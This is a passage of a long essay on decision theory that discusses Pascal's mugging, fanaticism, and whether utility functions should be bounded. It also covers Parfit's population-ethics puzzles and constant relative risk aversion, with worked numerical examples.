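An upper bound on utility limits how much Bostrom's offer can be worth, but Yudkowsky's threat requires a lower bound. For example, if utility is minus the number of people killed, it never exceeds zero, yet a person who maximises its expected value still pays the stranger making the threat.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, distinguishes positive from negative fanaticism. Positive fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, is a willingness to give up a guaranteed good for any chance, however small, of a large enough prize. Negative fanaticism is a willingness to accept any finite loss for certain to avoid any chance, however small, of a large enough finite loss. Russell thinks the two naturally go together, though this isn't logically necessary. Someone whose utility is bounded above but not below rejects positive fanaticism and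 accepts negative fanaticism.

The bound must also cover everything the person cares about, including both the number of people and how well or badly each life goes. The LessWrong post dismisses a threat to 3↑↑↑↑3 people because its writer assigns less and less utility to additional people. But, as a reader pointed out, a mugger could instead offer to create a single copy of one person, Alice, and give her an enormous amount of utility.

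Refusing to pay the mugger, however many victims he threatens, means accepting a fixed risk of an arbitrarily large disaster to save five dollars. So anyone who maximises expected utility and is sure they would refuse has a utility function that is bounded below, and the theorem about unlimited loss doesn't apply to it. People who refuse for reasons other than maximising expected utility may have utility functions with no lower bound.

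### Is the bound chosen to get the answer?

The philosopher Lara Buchak has worried that bounding the utility function seems ad hoc. Someone who first decides to refuse the mugger, and then picks a floor on utility high enough to guarantee refusal, hasn't learned anything about what they value.

The proof from the continuity axiom gives a reason for bounds that doesn't depend on Pascal's mugging. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* adds another, from the philosopher Vann McGee, who showed that a person with unbounded utility can be led to accept a series of bets that is certain to lose. A simple version uses a coin tossed until it lands heads. On the first bet, the person gains 3 units of utility if the first toss is heads and loses 1 otherwise. On the second, they gain 12 if the first heads comes on the second toss and lose 4 if it came on the first. On the third, they gain 34 if the first heads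 comes on the third toss and lose 13 if it came on the second. The series continues this way, and each bet has an expected value of 1. A person who accepts them all wins one bet, loses slightly more on the next, and ends up behind wherever the first heads comes. The prizes have to grow without limit, so nobody can construct the series for a person with bounded utility.

One reader compared this to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, where, as in Christiano's coin game, the answer depends on how we group the terms. Mathematicians conclude from this that some sums don't converge, not that there is a largest integer. The comparison is fair, but someone offered the bets still has to decide whether to accept them. A better reply is that nobody will ever face infinitely many bets, and McGee grants that his interest here is theoretical.

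The post's main evidence is introspection. Its writer imagines improving a utopia or worsening a dystopia, and finds that each change makes less difference than the last. If utility were the number of paper clips, each added clip would matter as much as the last. This is a reason to believe in a bound, but only for people who find the same thing, and one reader wondered whether the writer was overlooking ways in which things could get worse without limit. Which muggings a person refuses depends on where the bound lies, and neither introspection nor the continuity proof shows that.

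Someone who accepts these arguments might still be uncertain of them. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, a forum post, argues that any credence in an unbounded view will then determine what the person should do. If they think there is a 1% chance that every death counts fully without limit, the mugger only has to threaten 100 times as many people. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, explains that this problem affects the theory that we should treat moral uncertainty the way expected value theory treats uncertainty about facts. But the conclusion follows only if the person adds up value across moral views on a scale with no limit. That amounts to having an unbounded utility function overall, which someone with bounded preferences over all gambles doesn't have.

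### Ignoring small probabilities

A person can also refuse the mugger by treating very small probabilities as zero. The naturalist Buffon endorsed a fixed cut-off in 1777, and more recently the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended ignoring small probabilities. Smith's preferred version wouldn't stop the mugger, because in a gamble with finitely many outcomes it sets the cut-off below the probability of the least likely outcome.

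Someone who ignores probabilities below a fixed cut-off can still value saving a billion lives for certain a thousand times as much as saving a million, and can still have a utility function with no lower bound. This matters for incomplete objectives because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does not involve gambles. If people refuse the mugger only because they ignore small probabilities, a machine that maximises an incomplete proxy could still cause them an arbitrarily large loss.

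Smith argues that nobody can work with exact probabilities, so any reasonable rule must tolerate a small error. Smith concludes that since we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, we may also ignore those whose probability is within some small margin of zero. Wilkinson replies that this new rule would need a margin too, as would the rule after that, until we could ignore every outcome.

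Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over a long series of choices, but that people live only once, and a human life is too short for a bet on a tiny probability to have much chance of succeeding. Wilkinson finds this reasonable for choices about one's own life but less convincing for moral choices, because many people make those and some of their unlikely bets will succeed. But when the probabilities are tiny, this requires a great many people. If all 8 billion people on Earth paid a different mugger, and each payment had an independent 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of preventing a disaster, the chance that any of the payments prevented one would be less than one in a million.

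A more serious problem is that the effect of a fixed cut-off can depend on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose we ignore probabilities below one in a trillion, and a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. If it could happen in 10,000 equally likely ways, each has a probability of one in 10 trillion. We would then count the disaster if we treated it as one outcome but ignore it if we listed the ways separately. Expected utility with a bounded utility function gives the same answer either way.

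### Lowering the probability of large stakes

Another answer is to give hypotheses a lower probability when more is at stake. Yudkowsky considers a penalty on hypotheses that need a lot of computation. It would defeat the mugger, but he doubts it is true, because by the same reasoning we should suspect that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, which would take less computer memory than real ones.

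A commenter on the LessWrong post preferred to restrict beliefs so that expected value stays finite, as in the St Petersburg debate, and gave the example of a universe where each planet is worth 1 and the probability of exactly n planets is 1/2^n. Another reader objected that this requires a very strange prior. The objection holds for these particular numbers, which make a universe with even a thousand planets almost impossible. Probabilities that fall in proportion to 1/n³ would also keep the expected value finite, and would still allow for as many planets as astronomy suggests.

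The economist Robin Hanson suggested a narrower penalty. Huge numbers of people may well exist, but a random person who claims to control their fate is unlikely to do so. This is sensible and may be close to what people have in mind when they laugh at the mugger.

A hypothesis with a starting probability of 1/N becomes believable only after evidence about N times as likely if it is true as if it is false. When N is 3↑↑↑↑3, no one could collect that much evidence in a lifetime. A person with such a prior would still disbelieve the stranger even after the stranger took them outside the simulation and showed them the computer. A person with bounded utility can start with a higher probability, still refuse to pay, and change their mind when they see the computer.

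### Accepting the conclusion

Wilkinson argues that the supposedly absurd conclusion is correct, at least for moral choices. In his example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria or fund speculative research into computing with an exotic form of matter. The research has perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Wilkinson thinks funding the research is better, and would still be better if the number of lives were finite but large enough.

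He gives little weight to the intuition against paying the mugger, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, people were unwilling to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This evidence weakens the intuition, but it gives no reason to pay the mugger.

Wilkinson's positive arguments aim to show that rejecting fanaticism is even worse. One starts with a certain good and repeatedly gives up a little probability for a vastly larger prize. Another relies on scale independence, the principle that multiplying all the values in two gambles by the same number shouldn't change which is better. Suppose utility is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the amount of value. A 90% chance of x = 2 has an expected utility of 0.78 and is better than x = 1 for certain, which has 0.63. If every amount is multiplied by ten, the certain option becomes better,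 with a utility of almost 1 compared with the gamble's 0.9. Wilkinson finds it incoherent for units of moral value to count for less as they accumulate. That is persuasive if a theory of value has already fixed the units. But a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility comes from preferences over gambles, so someone who starts from those preferences needn't accept that there is a separate scale of value.

Wilkinson's most striking argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley. Suppose someone who rejects fanaticism compares a modest good for certain with a tiny chance of an enormous one. They don't know how much happiness and suffering there was in the Indus Valley, and they can't change it. If the amount could lie anywhere in a wide enough range, adding the modest good barely raises the chance that the total value of the world reaches any given level, while a tiny chance of a large enough good raises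 it more. The gamble then has at least as high a chance of reaching every level, and a higher chance of reaching some, so even people who reject expected value theory will normally call it better. Yet if the person also thinks that a known, unchangeable past is irrelevant, they can predict that after years of research into the Indus Valley they would no longer prefer the gamble, whatever they found. Wilkinson considers this deeply irrational.

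Russell answers that the general principle behind this argument is inconsistent with fanaticism. The principle is roughly that if you know what you would prefer whatever you learned, you should prefer it now. Unbounded preferences can violate it, as in the case of Lin, who valued every dollar equally and would pay to avoid hearing the result of her own St Petersburg ticket. Fanatics therefore can't use the general principle against their opponents.

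Russell makes a similar point about separability, the principle that if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when we add the same independent or correlated prospect in a distant galaxy to both. Beckstead and Thomas used this principle to argue for fanaticism. Let W be a St Petersburg gamble with a 1/2 chance of creating 2 happy lives, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Prospects X and Y depend on W's result and a separate coin toss. If the coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice W's result. If it lands tails, X and Y swap outcomes. X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7, and so on, so W is better than either. By separability, two copies of W should then be better than X and Y together. But X and Y together always create exactly twice W's result, which is the same as two copies of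 W.

Russell finds that narrower versions of both principles can still support fanaticism if we add stronger assumptions, and he doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. Wilkinson has since defended the argument from distant events against this kind of objection in *Ethics*. Bottomley and Williamson (2024) published a rebuttal in the same journal, *On the Offense against Fanaticism*.

Bounded expected utility avoids the Indus Valley problem. If the certain good has higher expected utility for every possible history of the valley, it also has higher expected utility when the history is unknown. But when utility is a bounded function of the world's total value, the better option can depend on the valley's history, even though nobody can change it.

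## Objections to bounded utility

A person with bounded utility can refuse Pascal's mugger, but the same preferences make them turn down some offers that look excellent. Beckstead and Thomas open their paper with a long series of such offers.

### The devil's trades

Suppose God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives 10 happy years with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise. The person accepts, and the devil offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, so they will almost certainly die that night.

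Every trade looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how good gambles are must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- Recklessness: an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough payoff is better than any sure good.
- Timidity: for some payoffs, no increase in size, however large, makes up for a slight fall in probability.
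- Non-transitivity: A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

If a theory isn't timid, then for every ticket there is a better one with a slightly lower probability of winning and a larger payoff. Enough trades bring the probability below any given level. If each trade cuts the probability by 0.1%, it takes about 27,600 trades to reach one in a trillion. If "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

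Beckstead and Thomas mostly set non-transitivity aside. In *Summary*, a short account of their paper, Francis asks how the last deal could fail to beat the first if the deals keep getting better. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post about the paradox, chooses none of the three options. It argues that formal decision theory breaks when values are huge, and that people can then put it aside without being irrational. That may be good advice for the person on the deathbed, but von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is part of the theory, so anyone who puts the theory aside for huge values also gives up the question of whether utility is bounded.

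Recklessness violates dominance principles, as the St Petersburg gamble shows, and Beckstead and Thomas argue that it also leads to an obsession with infinity. If a tiny chance of some finite payoff is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite payoff must be better too. They imagine that our descendants are rightly almost certain that no infinite payoff is possible, and can use their resources either to build a finite utopia or to look for infinite payoffs. If they were reckless, they would probably devote nearly everything to the search, and continue even as they became more certain that it would fail.

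### Where a ceiling stops the trades

Under expected utility theory, a person is timid about a good exactly when their utility for it has a ceiling. Suppose getting nothing has a utility of 0. If there is no ceiling, the devil can always make up for a 0.1% cut in probability by offering a prize with just over 0.1% more utility. If the ceiling is 1 and the present prize has a utility above 0.999, he can't make up for the cut, because even a prize at the ceiling would be too small an improvement.

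For example, suppose that t more happy years have a utility of 1 − e^(−t/100).

| Trades accepted | Happy years | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 0.631 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.9970 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 0.9960 |

This person makes three trades and then stops, with a 99.7% chance of living another 1,000 years. They would refuse the fourth trade no matter how many years the devil offered.

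That doesn't seem absurd for a choice about one's own life. Francis finds timidity much harder to accept when each ticket saves ten times as many other people, because taking another ticket then seems clearly better every time.

### Bounded value and bounded utility

People resist a ceiling on utility in moral cases partly because it seems to make the billionth person saved matter less than the first. But utility can be bounded even if value is not. The value of an outcome is how good it is, while its utility determines which gambles a person should choose. Expected value theory treats the two as the same, but expected utility theory requires only that better outcomes have higher utility.

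Suppose the value of saving n people is n, and its utility is n/(n + 1 trillion). Every extra person adds the same value, and saving more people is always better, but utility never reaches 1. Beckstead and Thomas call this "pure" risk aversion, because it is aversion to risk in value itself. Someone with this utility function can consistently believe that all lives matter equally, but they won't accept a slightly lower chance of saving an enormous number of people in order to save even more.

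The distinction assumes that we can measure how much better one outcome is than another without looking at choices between gambles. Russell points out that only some theories provide such a scale. The philosopher John Broome thinks the question "how much better?" is at best ambiguous. On his view, someone with a bounded utility function can't use this reply. Critics also can't complain that the bound undervalues later lives, because there is no separate scale on which to undervalue them.

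The reply also depends on how we understand attitudes to risk. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, a function r, separate from the utility function, represents these attitudes, and a chance p of a prize with utility u is worth r(p) × u. If u has no ceiling, this product can be arbitrarily large for any p above zero, so even extreme risk aversion doesn't prevent recklessness. Someone who accepts Buchak's theory and wants a ceiling would have to put it on the value of outcomes after all.

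For incomplete objectives, a floor on utility doesn't guarantee a limit to the loss of value. For example, if value is minus the number of deaths and utility is a bounded function of value, a machine could cause any number of deaths while the loss of utility stayed below a fixed limit.

### Ten times as many lives, or one fewer

Timid people may say that a slight cut in the probability of an enormous benefit is serious. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a case in which the cut affects only an unlikely benefit. A raffle ticket has a 0.1 chance of winning, which would activate a mechanism that saves 1,000 people. Suppose a timid person considers this no worse than a 0.099 chance of saving any number of people, however large.

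The first change makes the mechanism usually save 10,000 people, but gives it a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. This seems much better, since if the ticket wins, the mechanism will almost certainly save ten times as many people, and at worst it will save one fewer. The next version usually saves 100,000 people, and 998 if it fails. After 1,000 changes, the mechanism saves 10^1003 people if it works and nobody if it fails, so the ticket gives a 0.099 chance of saving that many. If each change is an improvement and betterness is transitive, the timid person was wrong.

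A person with bounded utility must reject one of the changes in some versions of the case, but perhaps not in this one. Suppose the utility of saving n people is 1 − e^(−n/10^10). The utility of saving a thousand people is far below the upper bound, and this person values the final mechanism about 10 million times as much as the original. The problem arises if the original mechanism saves 100 billion people. The person then accepts the first change, which raises the usual number to a trillion, but rejects the second, which raises it to 10 trillion. They give more weight to the one extra death if the mechanism fails than to the trillions of extra lives saved if it works, although it is 99 times as likely to work as to fail.

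Defenders of bounds can reply that intuitions about saving trillions of people are as unreliable as those behind Aumann's argument. But this only partly answers the raffle, because we don't need to imagine how good it is to save a trillion people to judge that saving ten times as many matters more than one much less likely death.

Another case makes the aversion to risk more vivid. A fair coin decides between a very long happy life and a short period of misery:

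| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10^80 happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If 10^10 years brings a person close enough to the upper bound on utility, the extra years in B are worth less than avoiding one second of misery, so A is better. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) gives a moral version in which one additional headache outweighs an equally likely gain of a huge number of additional happy lives.

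Beckstead and Thomas stipulate that 10^10 years is close enough to the ceiling, but whether it is depends on the shape of the utility function. With 1 − e^(−t/100), the remaining distance to the ceiling of 1 is far too small to matter. With t/(t + 100), which has the same ceiling, the distance is about 10^−8. If a second of misery is as bad as a happy second is good, it lowers utility by only about 3 × 10^−10, so B is better. The same person would choose A if it offered 10^12 years instead of 10^10. The problem therefore still arises when a utility function approaches its ceiling slowly, but only at longer durations.

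### Lives in distant galaxies

If utility is a bounded function of the total value of the universe, the importance of what we do depends on what happens elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas object that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty can't become trivial just because many good things happened long ago in remote galaxies.

They show that every timid theory has a similar problem. Consider two ways of creating happy lives, where N is a trillion times n, and p is more than a trillion times q:

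| Option | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | n lives | n lives | none |
| Bold | n + N lives | none | none |

For some numbers of this kind, timidity implies that Bold is not better, because it has a slightly lower chance of creating any lives at all. But n lives exist with probability p under both options. Suppose those lives are in another galaxy and our choice has no effect on them. Here is the part that we can affect:

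| Option | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | none | n lives | none |
| Bold | N lives | none | none |

Bold now offers over a trillion times the chance of a trillion times as many lives, so it is obviously better. In Francis's version, the n lives depend on whether a stranger in the distant galaxy tries to save them. A timid person's choice can therefore depend on a decision by someone they will never meet.

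The argument relies on separability, which reckless people can't fully satisfy either. Russell proves this with St Petersburg gambles for reckless people who care only about the number of happy lives and respect dominance. A version of separability that covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes is consistent and is enough for the argument, but Russell doubts that anyone has a reason to accept it without also accepting the full principle.

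Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, agrees that this restriction is poorly motivated. The restriction would still allow a choice today to depend on whether the Egyptian queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg game. He proposes instead that separability applies when the distant events are statistically independent of the options. His proposal doesn't cover Bold and Cautious, because the distant lives exist exactly when Bold succeeds, but it does cover the Indus Valley case, where it implies that the long shot was better all along.

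The new principle rules out much more than bounded utility. Wilkinson acknowledges that, together with dominance, it implies almost every verdict of expected value theory. It therefore forbids preferring to save 10 lives for certain over a coin toss between saving 5 and saving 16. Anyone who thinks that preference is reasonable has grounds to reject the principle, whatever they think about bounded utility. Wilkinson also can't use the obvious argument for the principle, which derives it from a sure-thing principle for infinite lists. The story of Lin's tickets shows that fanatics have to reject the latter. He turns instead to a narrower principle, for cases where each possible past leaves a person with the same two options, shifted by a fixed amount.

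Some bounded functions are less sensitive to distant events than others. Suppose utility is −e^(−x), where x is total value. This function has a ceiling but no floor. If distant events add a known amount b, every utility is multiplied by the same positive number, e^(−b), so no choice changes. The same is true if b is uncertain but independent of the options, unless very bad values of b are so likely that expected utility is minus infinity. Among continuous functions that always rise, only straight lines and exponentials leave every choice unchanged when a known amount is added. If total value can be any number, someone whose utility has both a ceiling and a floor must therefore let some choices depend on distant events, even ones they know about and can't change.

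Russell describes a way to keep full separability and bounded utility by dropping the assumption that only the total matters. This approach gives nearby and distant events their own bounded utility functions and adds the two, so what happens far away never affects choices about what happens here. The drawback is that distant gains can't always make up for nearby losses. For instance, if each part has a utility of 1 − e^(−x) and both start at x = 3, losing everything nearby lowers total utility by 0.95, and no improvement to the distant part can raise it by more than 0.05. The location of happy lives then matters as well as their number, which Russell admits is strange.

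### Not knowing how close the ceiling is

Nobody knows how much value the universe contains, so a person whose utility is a bounded function of total value doesn't know how close their utility is to its upper bound. They have to weight each possible total by its probability. Cases in which utility is far from the bound can then dominate the decision, even if they are unlikely.

Beckstead and Thomas call their example of this "lingering doubt". Everyone in Utopia has an extremely good life, and its historians are almost sure that past lives were just as good. They can't quite rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide a terrible past. The Utopians can choose a policy that modestly benefits everyone alive if the past was good, or one that gives a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the records are false.

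For example, let utility be 1 − e^(−x), where x is total value, and suppose the records are false with probability 1 in 1,000. Total value is 20 if the past was good and 2 if it was terrible. Benefiting everyone adds 1 to total value, and benefiting a few adds 0.01.

| Policy | Added utility if it takes effect | Probability | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| benefit everyone if the past was good | 1.3 × 10^−9 | 0.999 | 1.3 × 10^−9 |
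| benefit a few if the past was terrible | 1.3 × 10^−3 | 0.001 | 1.3 × 10^−6 |

Under bounded utility, the Utopians should choose the policy for the few, which is about 1,000 times better in expectation. They should prefer the other policy only if the chance of false records is below about one in a million. A person might adopt bounded utility to avoid long shots and then find that it recommends this long shot. Beckstead and Thomas also object that helping everyone alive should be an important consideration in its own right.

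Other timid theories also recommend long shots. Beckstead and Thomas examine tail discounting, which improves on ignoring small probabilities by disregarding the best and worst extremes of a gamble except to break ties. If the cut-off is 1 in 100,000 and value is unbounded, any sure good is worse than a 0.000011 probability of a large enough payoff. But a chance of creating 10^80 lives that falls just below the cut-off is no better than a very slightly higher chance, just above it, of creating one life.

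Uncertainty about total value can also make a person with bounded utility less cautious. Someone whose utility is the sigmoid of total value, starting from zero, prefers a guaranteed gain of 4 to a coin toss between 0 and 10. If the starting total is instead equally likely to be anywhere from −50 to 50, their expected utility rises almost exactly linearly for gains of this size. The guaranteed 4 then has an expected utility of 0.54 and the toss has 0.55, so they choose the toss.

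When gains and losses are small compared with their uncertainty about the starting total, such a person behaves much like someone who maximises expected value. The ceiling and floor still limit what they will risk to win enormous prizes or avoid enormous disasters. This makes bounded utility look more reasonable in everyday choices, but research into distant galaxies could then change those choices. For example, if they learned that the starting total was 0, they would go back to preferring the guaranteed 4.

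### Gambling between catastrophes

The devil's trades have a negative version, in which the payoffs are years of suffering. Negative recklessness is essentially what Russell calls negative fanaticism. A negatively timid person sometimes refuses a reduction in the suffering a possible disaster would cause, however large the reduction, if accepting it would make the disaster slightly more likely. Under expected utility theory, a person is negatively timid exactly when their utility is bounded below.

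When utility is close to its lower bound, further harm barely reduces it, so an agent becomes willing to gamble. Suppose a government's utility is e^(−d), where d is the number of deaths in billions. Utility is 1 if nobody dies and approaches a lower bound of 0 as deaths increase. The government must choose between a certain disaster and a gamble with a 10% chance of a smaller disaster and a 90% chance of a larger one.

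| Certain disaster | Gamble | Utility of the certain disaster | Expected utility of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million deaths | 10% chance of 1 million, 90% chance of 8 million | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| 4 billion deaths | 10% chance of 1 billion, 90% chance of 8 billion | 0.018 | 0.037 |

When the deaths are in the millions, the government accepts the certain disaster. When they are in the billions, it gambles, although gambling raises the expected number of deaths from 4 billion to 7.3 billion. It would still gamble even if the larger disaster killed trillions of people, because the 10% chance of only a billion deaths would still be worth about 0.037.

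Kosonen gives a more grotesque example, with two options whose outcomes depend on a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the first option creates many unhappy lives and the second creates far more. If it lands tails, the first option gives one person a lollipop and the second gives two people one each. If the utilities of both heads outcomes are close enough to the lower bound, the extra lollipop gives the second option higher expected utility.

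Beckstead and Thomas think this attraction to risk makes their arguments especially strong against negative timidity. Someone who won't gamble a wonderful life for an even better one is easier to sympathise with than someone who gambles with billions of deaths. Distinguishing value from utility doesn't help much, because the government can sincerely believe that every death is equally bad and still make the choice that people find appalling.

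A lower floor helps more. If utility is e^(−deaths/10^23), the government accepts 4 billion certain deaths, and it gambles in this way only when deaths number around 10^23. But the lower the floor, the smaller the probabilities at which it gives in to a mugger. With no floor, the government becomes negatively reckless, meaning that it would allow 4 billion certain deaths to avoid a one-in-10^30 chance of something bad enough. A very low floor seems better than either a high floor or none, since it confines the objectionable gambles to disasters larger than any government will have to choose between.

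### Better for no one and worse for some

Kosonen raises a different problem for people who value outcomes by adding up everyone's well-being. In the first chapter of her thesis, she proves that combining this view with a bounded utility function of total well-being violates Ex Ante Pareto. Under this principle, one gamble is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

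Suppose overall utility is 1 − e^(−w), where w is total well-being, and Alice is the only person. She can have a well-being of 1 for certain, or a coin toss between 1.6 and 0.5. If the option with higher expected well-being is always better for Alice, the toss is better for her, since its expected well-being is 1.05. But expected overall utility is 0.63 for the safe option and 0.60 for the toss, so the safe option is better overall, even though it is worse for Alice and affects nobody else.

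We could avoid this by assuming that Alice's own good involves the same aversion to risk, so that her utility is also 1 − e^(−w). The problem returns when there are other people. Suppose the toss is now between 3 and 0.5, which is better for Alice than a certain 1 because its expected utility is 0.67 rather than 0.63. Whatever Alice does, other people have a total well-being of 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails.

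| Alice's option | Total if heads | Total if tails | Expected overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| certain 1 | 11 | 1 | 0.82 |
| toss between 3 and 0.5 | 13 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

Alice's gain adds almost nothing because it comes when the world's value is already close to the upper bound, while her loss counts almost fully because it comes when that value is far below the bound. The certain option is therefore better overall, even though it is worse for her and no better for anyone else.

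If overall utility has both a ceiling and a floor, the problem remains whatever Alice's attitude to risk. Kosonen compares leaving Alice's well-being unchanged with a coin toss that raises or lowers it by a fixed amount. If the toss were at least as good overall for every level of other people's well-being, each step up in the total would add at least as much utility as the one before, and utility would have no ceiling. If leaving things unchanged were always at least as good, each step down would lower utility by at least as much as the one before, and utility would have no floor. With both bounds, which option is better overall must sometimes depend on how well off the others are. Which option is better for Alice does not depend on this, so in some worlds the overall ranking differs from the ranking for Alice.

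This fits a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under the theorem, overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities if the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms hold for both each person's good and overall good, and Ex Ante Pareto also holds. Such a sum is unbounded if everyone has equal weight and the number of people has no limit. Someone who wants to keep both the axioms and a bound must give up Ex Ante Pareto.

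The conflict arises only if the population size can vary. If each person in a fixed group of 8 billion has a utility between 0 and 1, the sum of their utilities lies between 0 and 8 billion and satisfies Ex Ante Pareto. A machine that affects only those people can do no worse than leave each of them at their own worst outcome, where the sum is 0. But the sum's range is 8 billion times one person's, so the bounds protect only weakly against tiny probabilities of huge stakes.

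Kosonen also considers averaging people's utilities instead of adding them, which keeps the result bounded however many people there are. But if the existing average is high enough, it can then be better to add people with lives worth not living than a much larger number of people with good lives. She notes that ignoring small probabilities also violates Ex Ante Pareto, so the principle gives no reason to prefer that approach to bounded utility.

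Beckstead and Thomas apply Harsanyi's theorem to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, with each theory taking the place of an individual. The Pareto condition then requires the person to prefer one gamble to another if every theory they find at all credible ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. If each theory and the person's own preferences follow expected utility theory, the person's utility is a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, and every weight is positive. If one of these theories has a utility function with no lower bound, the person's utility has no lower bound either, however little they believe that theory, unless the other theories' utilities happen to cancel it out.

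Some philosophers avoid this by rejecting the Pareto condition for moral theories. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman argue that people should follow the theory they find most likely. Someone who finds a bounded theory most likely can then have bounded preferences, but must ignore the other theories even when the bounded theory ranks two options equally and all the others rank the same option higher.

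## Utility bounded above but not below

Some utility functions are bounded above but not below, such as −e^(−x) for any real number x and −1/c for positive c. The upper bound makes a person with either function refuse the devil's later trades. Unlike people whose utility is near a lower bound, they never become willing to gamble between catastrophes. But the theorem about incomplete objectives can still apply to them, because an upper bound doesn't limit losses.

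### Suffering that doesn't level off

People who favor a utility function bounded above but not below usually think that additional good things matter less as they accumulate, but that additional bad things keep their full weight. Beckstead and Thomas cite a 1973 book chapter by the philosopher Bernard Williams as the classic statement of the idea that extra years of happy life have bounded value. They are more doubtful about a lower bound, understandably, because someone might tire of happiness after ten thousand years, but it is harder to believe that the ten-thousandth year of torture hardly matters.

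In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considers a similar asymmetry in how value depends on the number of people. He wants to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, that ten billion people with excellent lives would be worse than some enormous population with lives barely worth living. One way is to limit the total value of extra happy lives. If the first life is worth 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4 and so on, the total never exceeds 2, so a larger population can't always make up for lower quality of life.

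Parfit then asks whether the badness of suffering could have a limit too, and imagines two hells. In one, ten innocent people suffer great agony for fifty years. In the other, ten million suffer the same agony for one day less. If the badness of suffering had a limit, past some point it would not matter how many more people were in agony. Parfit finds this much harder to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion, and holds that the "badness of extra suffering never declines."

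Negative utilitarians, who count only suffering, hold the simplest version of the asymmetric view. They define utility as minus the amount of suffering, so utility can't exceed 0 but has no lower bound. The obvious objection is that an empty world has a utility of 0, so no world could be better.

As with lives saved, though, value can be unbounded while utility is bounded, so a person can agree with everything Parfit says about the two hells and still have a utility function that is bounded below. Their utility would be unbounded below only if they were also negatively reckless, accepting any certain loss to avoid a tiny chance of something bad enough.

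### The Absurd Conclusion

Parfit himself gives up the asymmetry. He limits the value of happy lives separately for each period of history, which makes the value of a life depend on when the person lives.

Suppose the happy lives in any one century are worth at most 100, and ten billion people are enough to reach that limit. One person in every ten billion has an illness that makes their life not worth living, and each such life is worth −1, without limit. Now compare two futures that contain the same ten trillion lives:

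| When people live | Value of the happy lives | Value of the 1,000 unhappy lives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten billion in each of 1,000 centuries | 100,000 | −1,000 | 99,000 |
| all ten trillion in one century | 100 | −1,000 | −900 |

The first future is very good and the second is worse than nothing, although they differ only in when people live. Parfit calls this the Absurd Conclusion and says he cannot believe it. He rejects any limit on the badness of suffering, so he removes the limit on the value of happiness.

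He then needs another way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. One option is that lives below a certain quality add no value, even if they are worth living. But then a future with no people would be better than a long enough future in which, for each person who suffers, ten billion people have lives just below that level. The other option, that no number of mediocre lives is worth as much as one blissful life, has a similar consequence. He finds both implausible, though less so than the Absurd Conclusion.

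We could instead apply the limit of 100 to the whole of history. The dates then no longer matter, but both futures in the table are worth −900, so a long future in which almost everyone flourishes is worse than no future.

The problem comes from limiting happiness before subtracting suffering. If we instead add up everyone's well-being to get a total x and set utility equal to −e^(−x), utility still has a ceiling and no floor, but enough happy lives can outweigh any number of unhappy ones, and dates make no difference. However, this function ranks outcomes by total well-being, so it brings back the Repugnant Conclusion, which Parfit wanted a limit to avoid. The asymmetric view can still be held as a view about gambles, but population ethics supports it less than it seemed to.

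### Constant relative risk aversion

Economists routinely use functions with a ceiling and no floor, for reasons that have little to do with suffering. The standard formula for the utility of consumption c is

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

with log c in its place when γ = 1. The number γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, defined as −c × u″(c)/u′(c). Because it is the same at every level of consumption, a person with this function takes the same attitude to losing a tenth of their consumption whether they are rich or poor. Their marginal utility, the rate at which utility rises with consumption, is c^(−γ).

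| γ | u(c) | As c approaches 0 | As c grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2√c | approaches a floor of 0 | rises without limit |
| 1 | log c | falls without limit | rises without limit |
| 2 | −1/c | falls without limit | approaches a ceiling of 0 |

Any γ above 1 gives utility a ceiling of 0 and no floor. With γ = 2 and current consumption set at 1, utility is −1. It would fall to −2 if consumption halved and to −100 if consumption dropped to 1% of its current level. Any increase in consumption, however large, would add less than 1. Someone with this utility function would therefore refuse a fair coin toss that could halve their consumption, no matter how much they could win.

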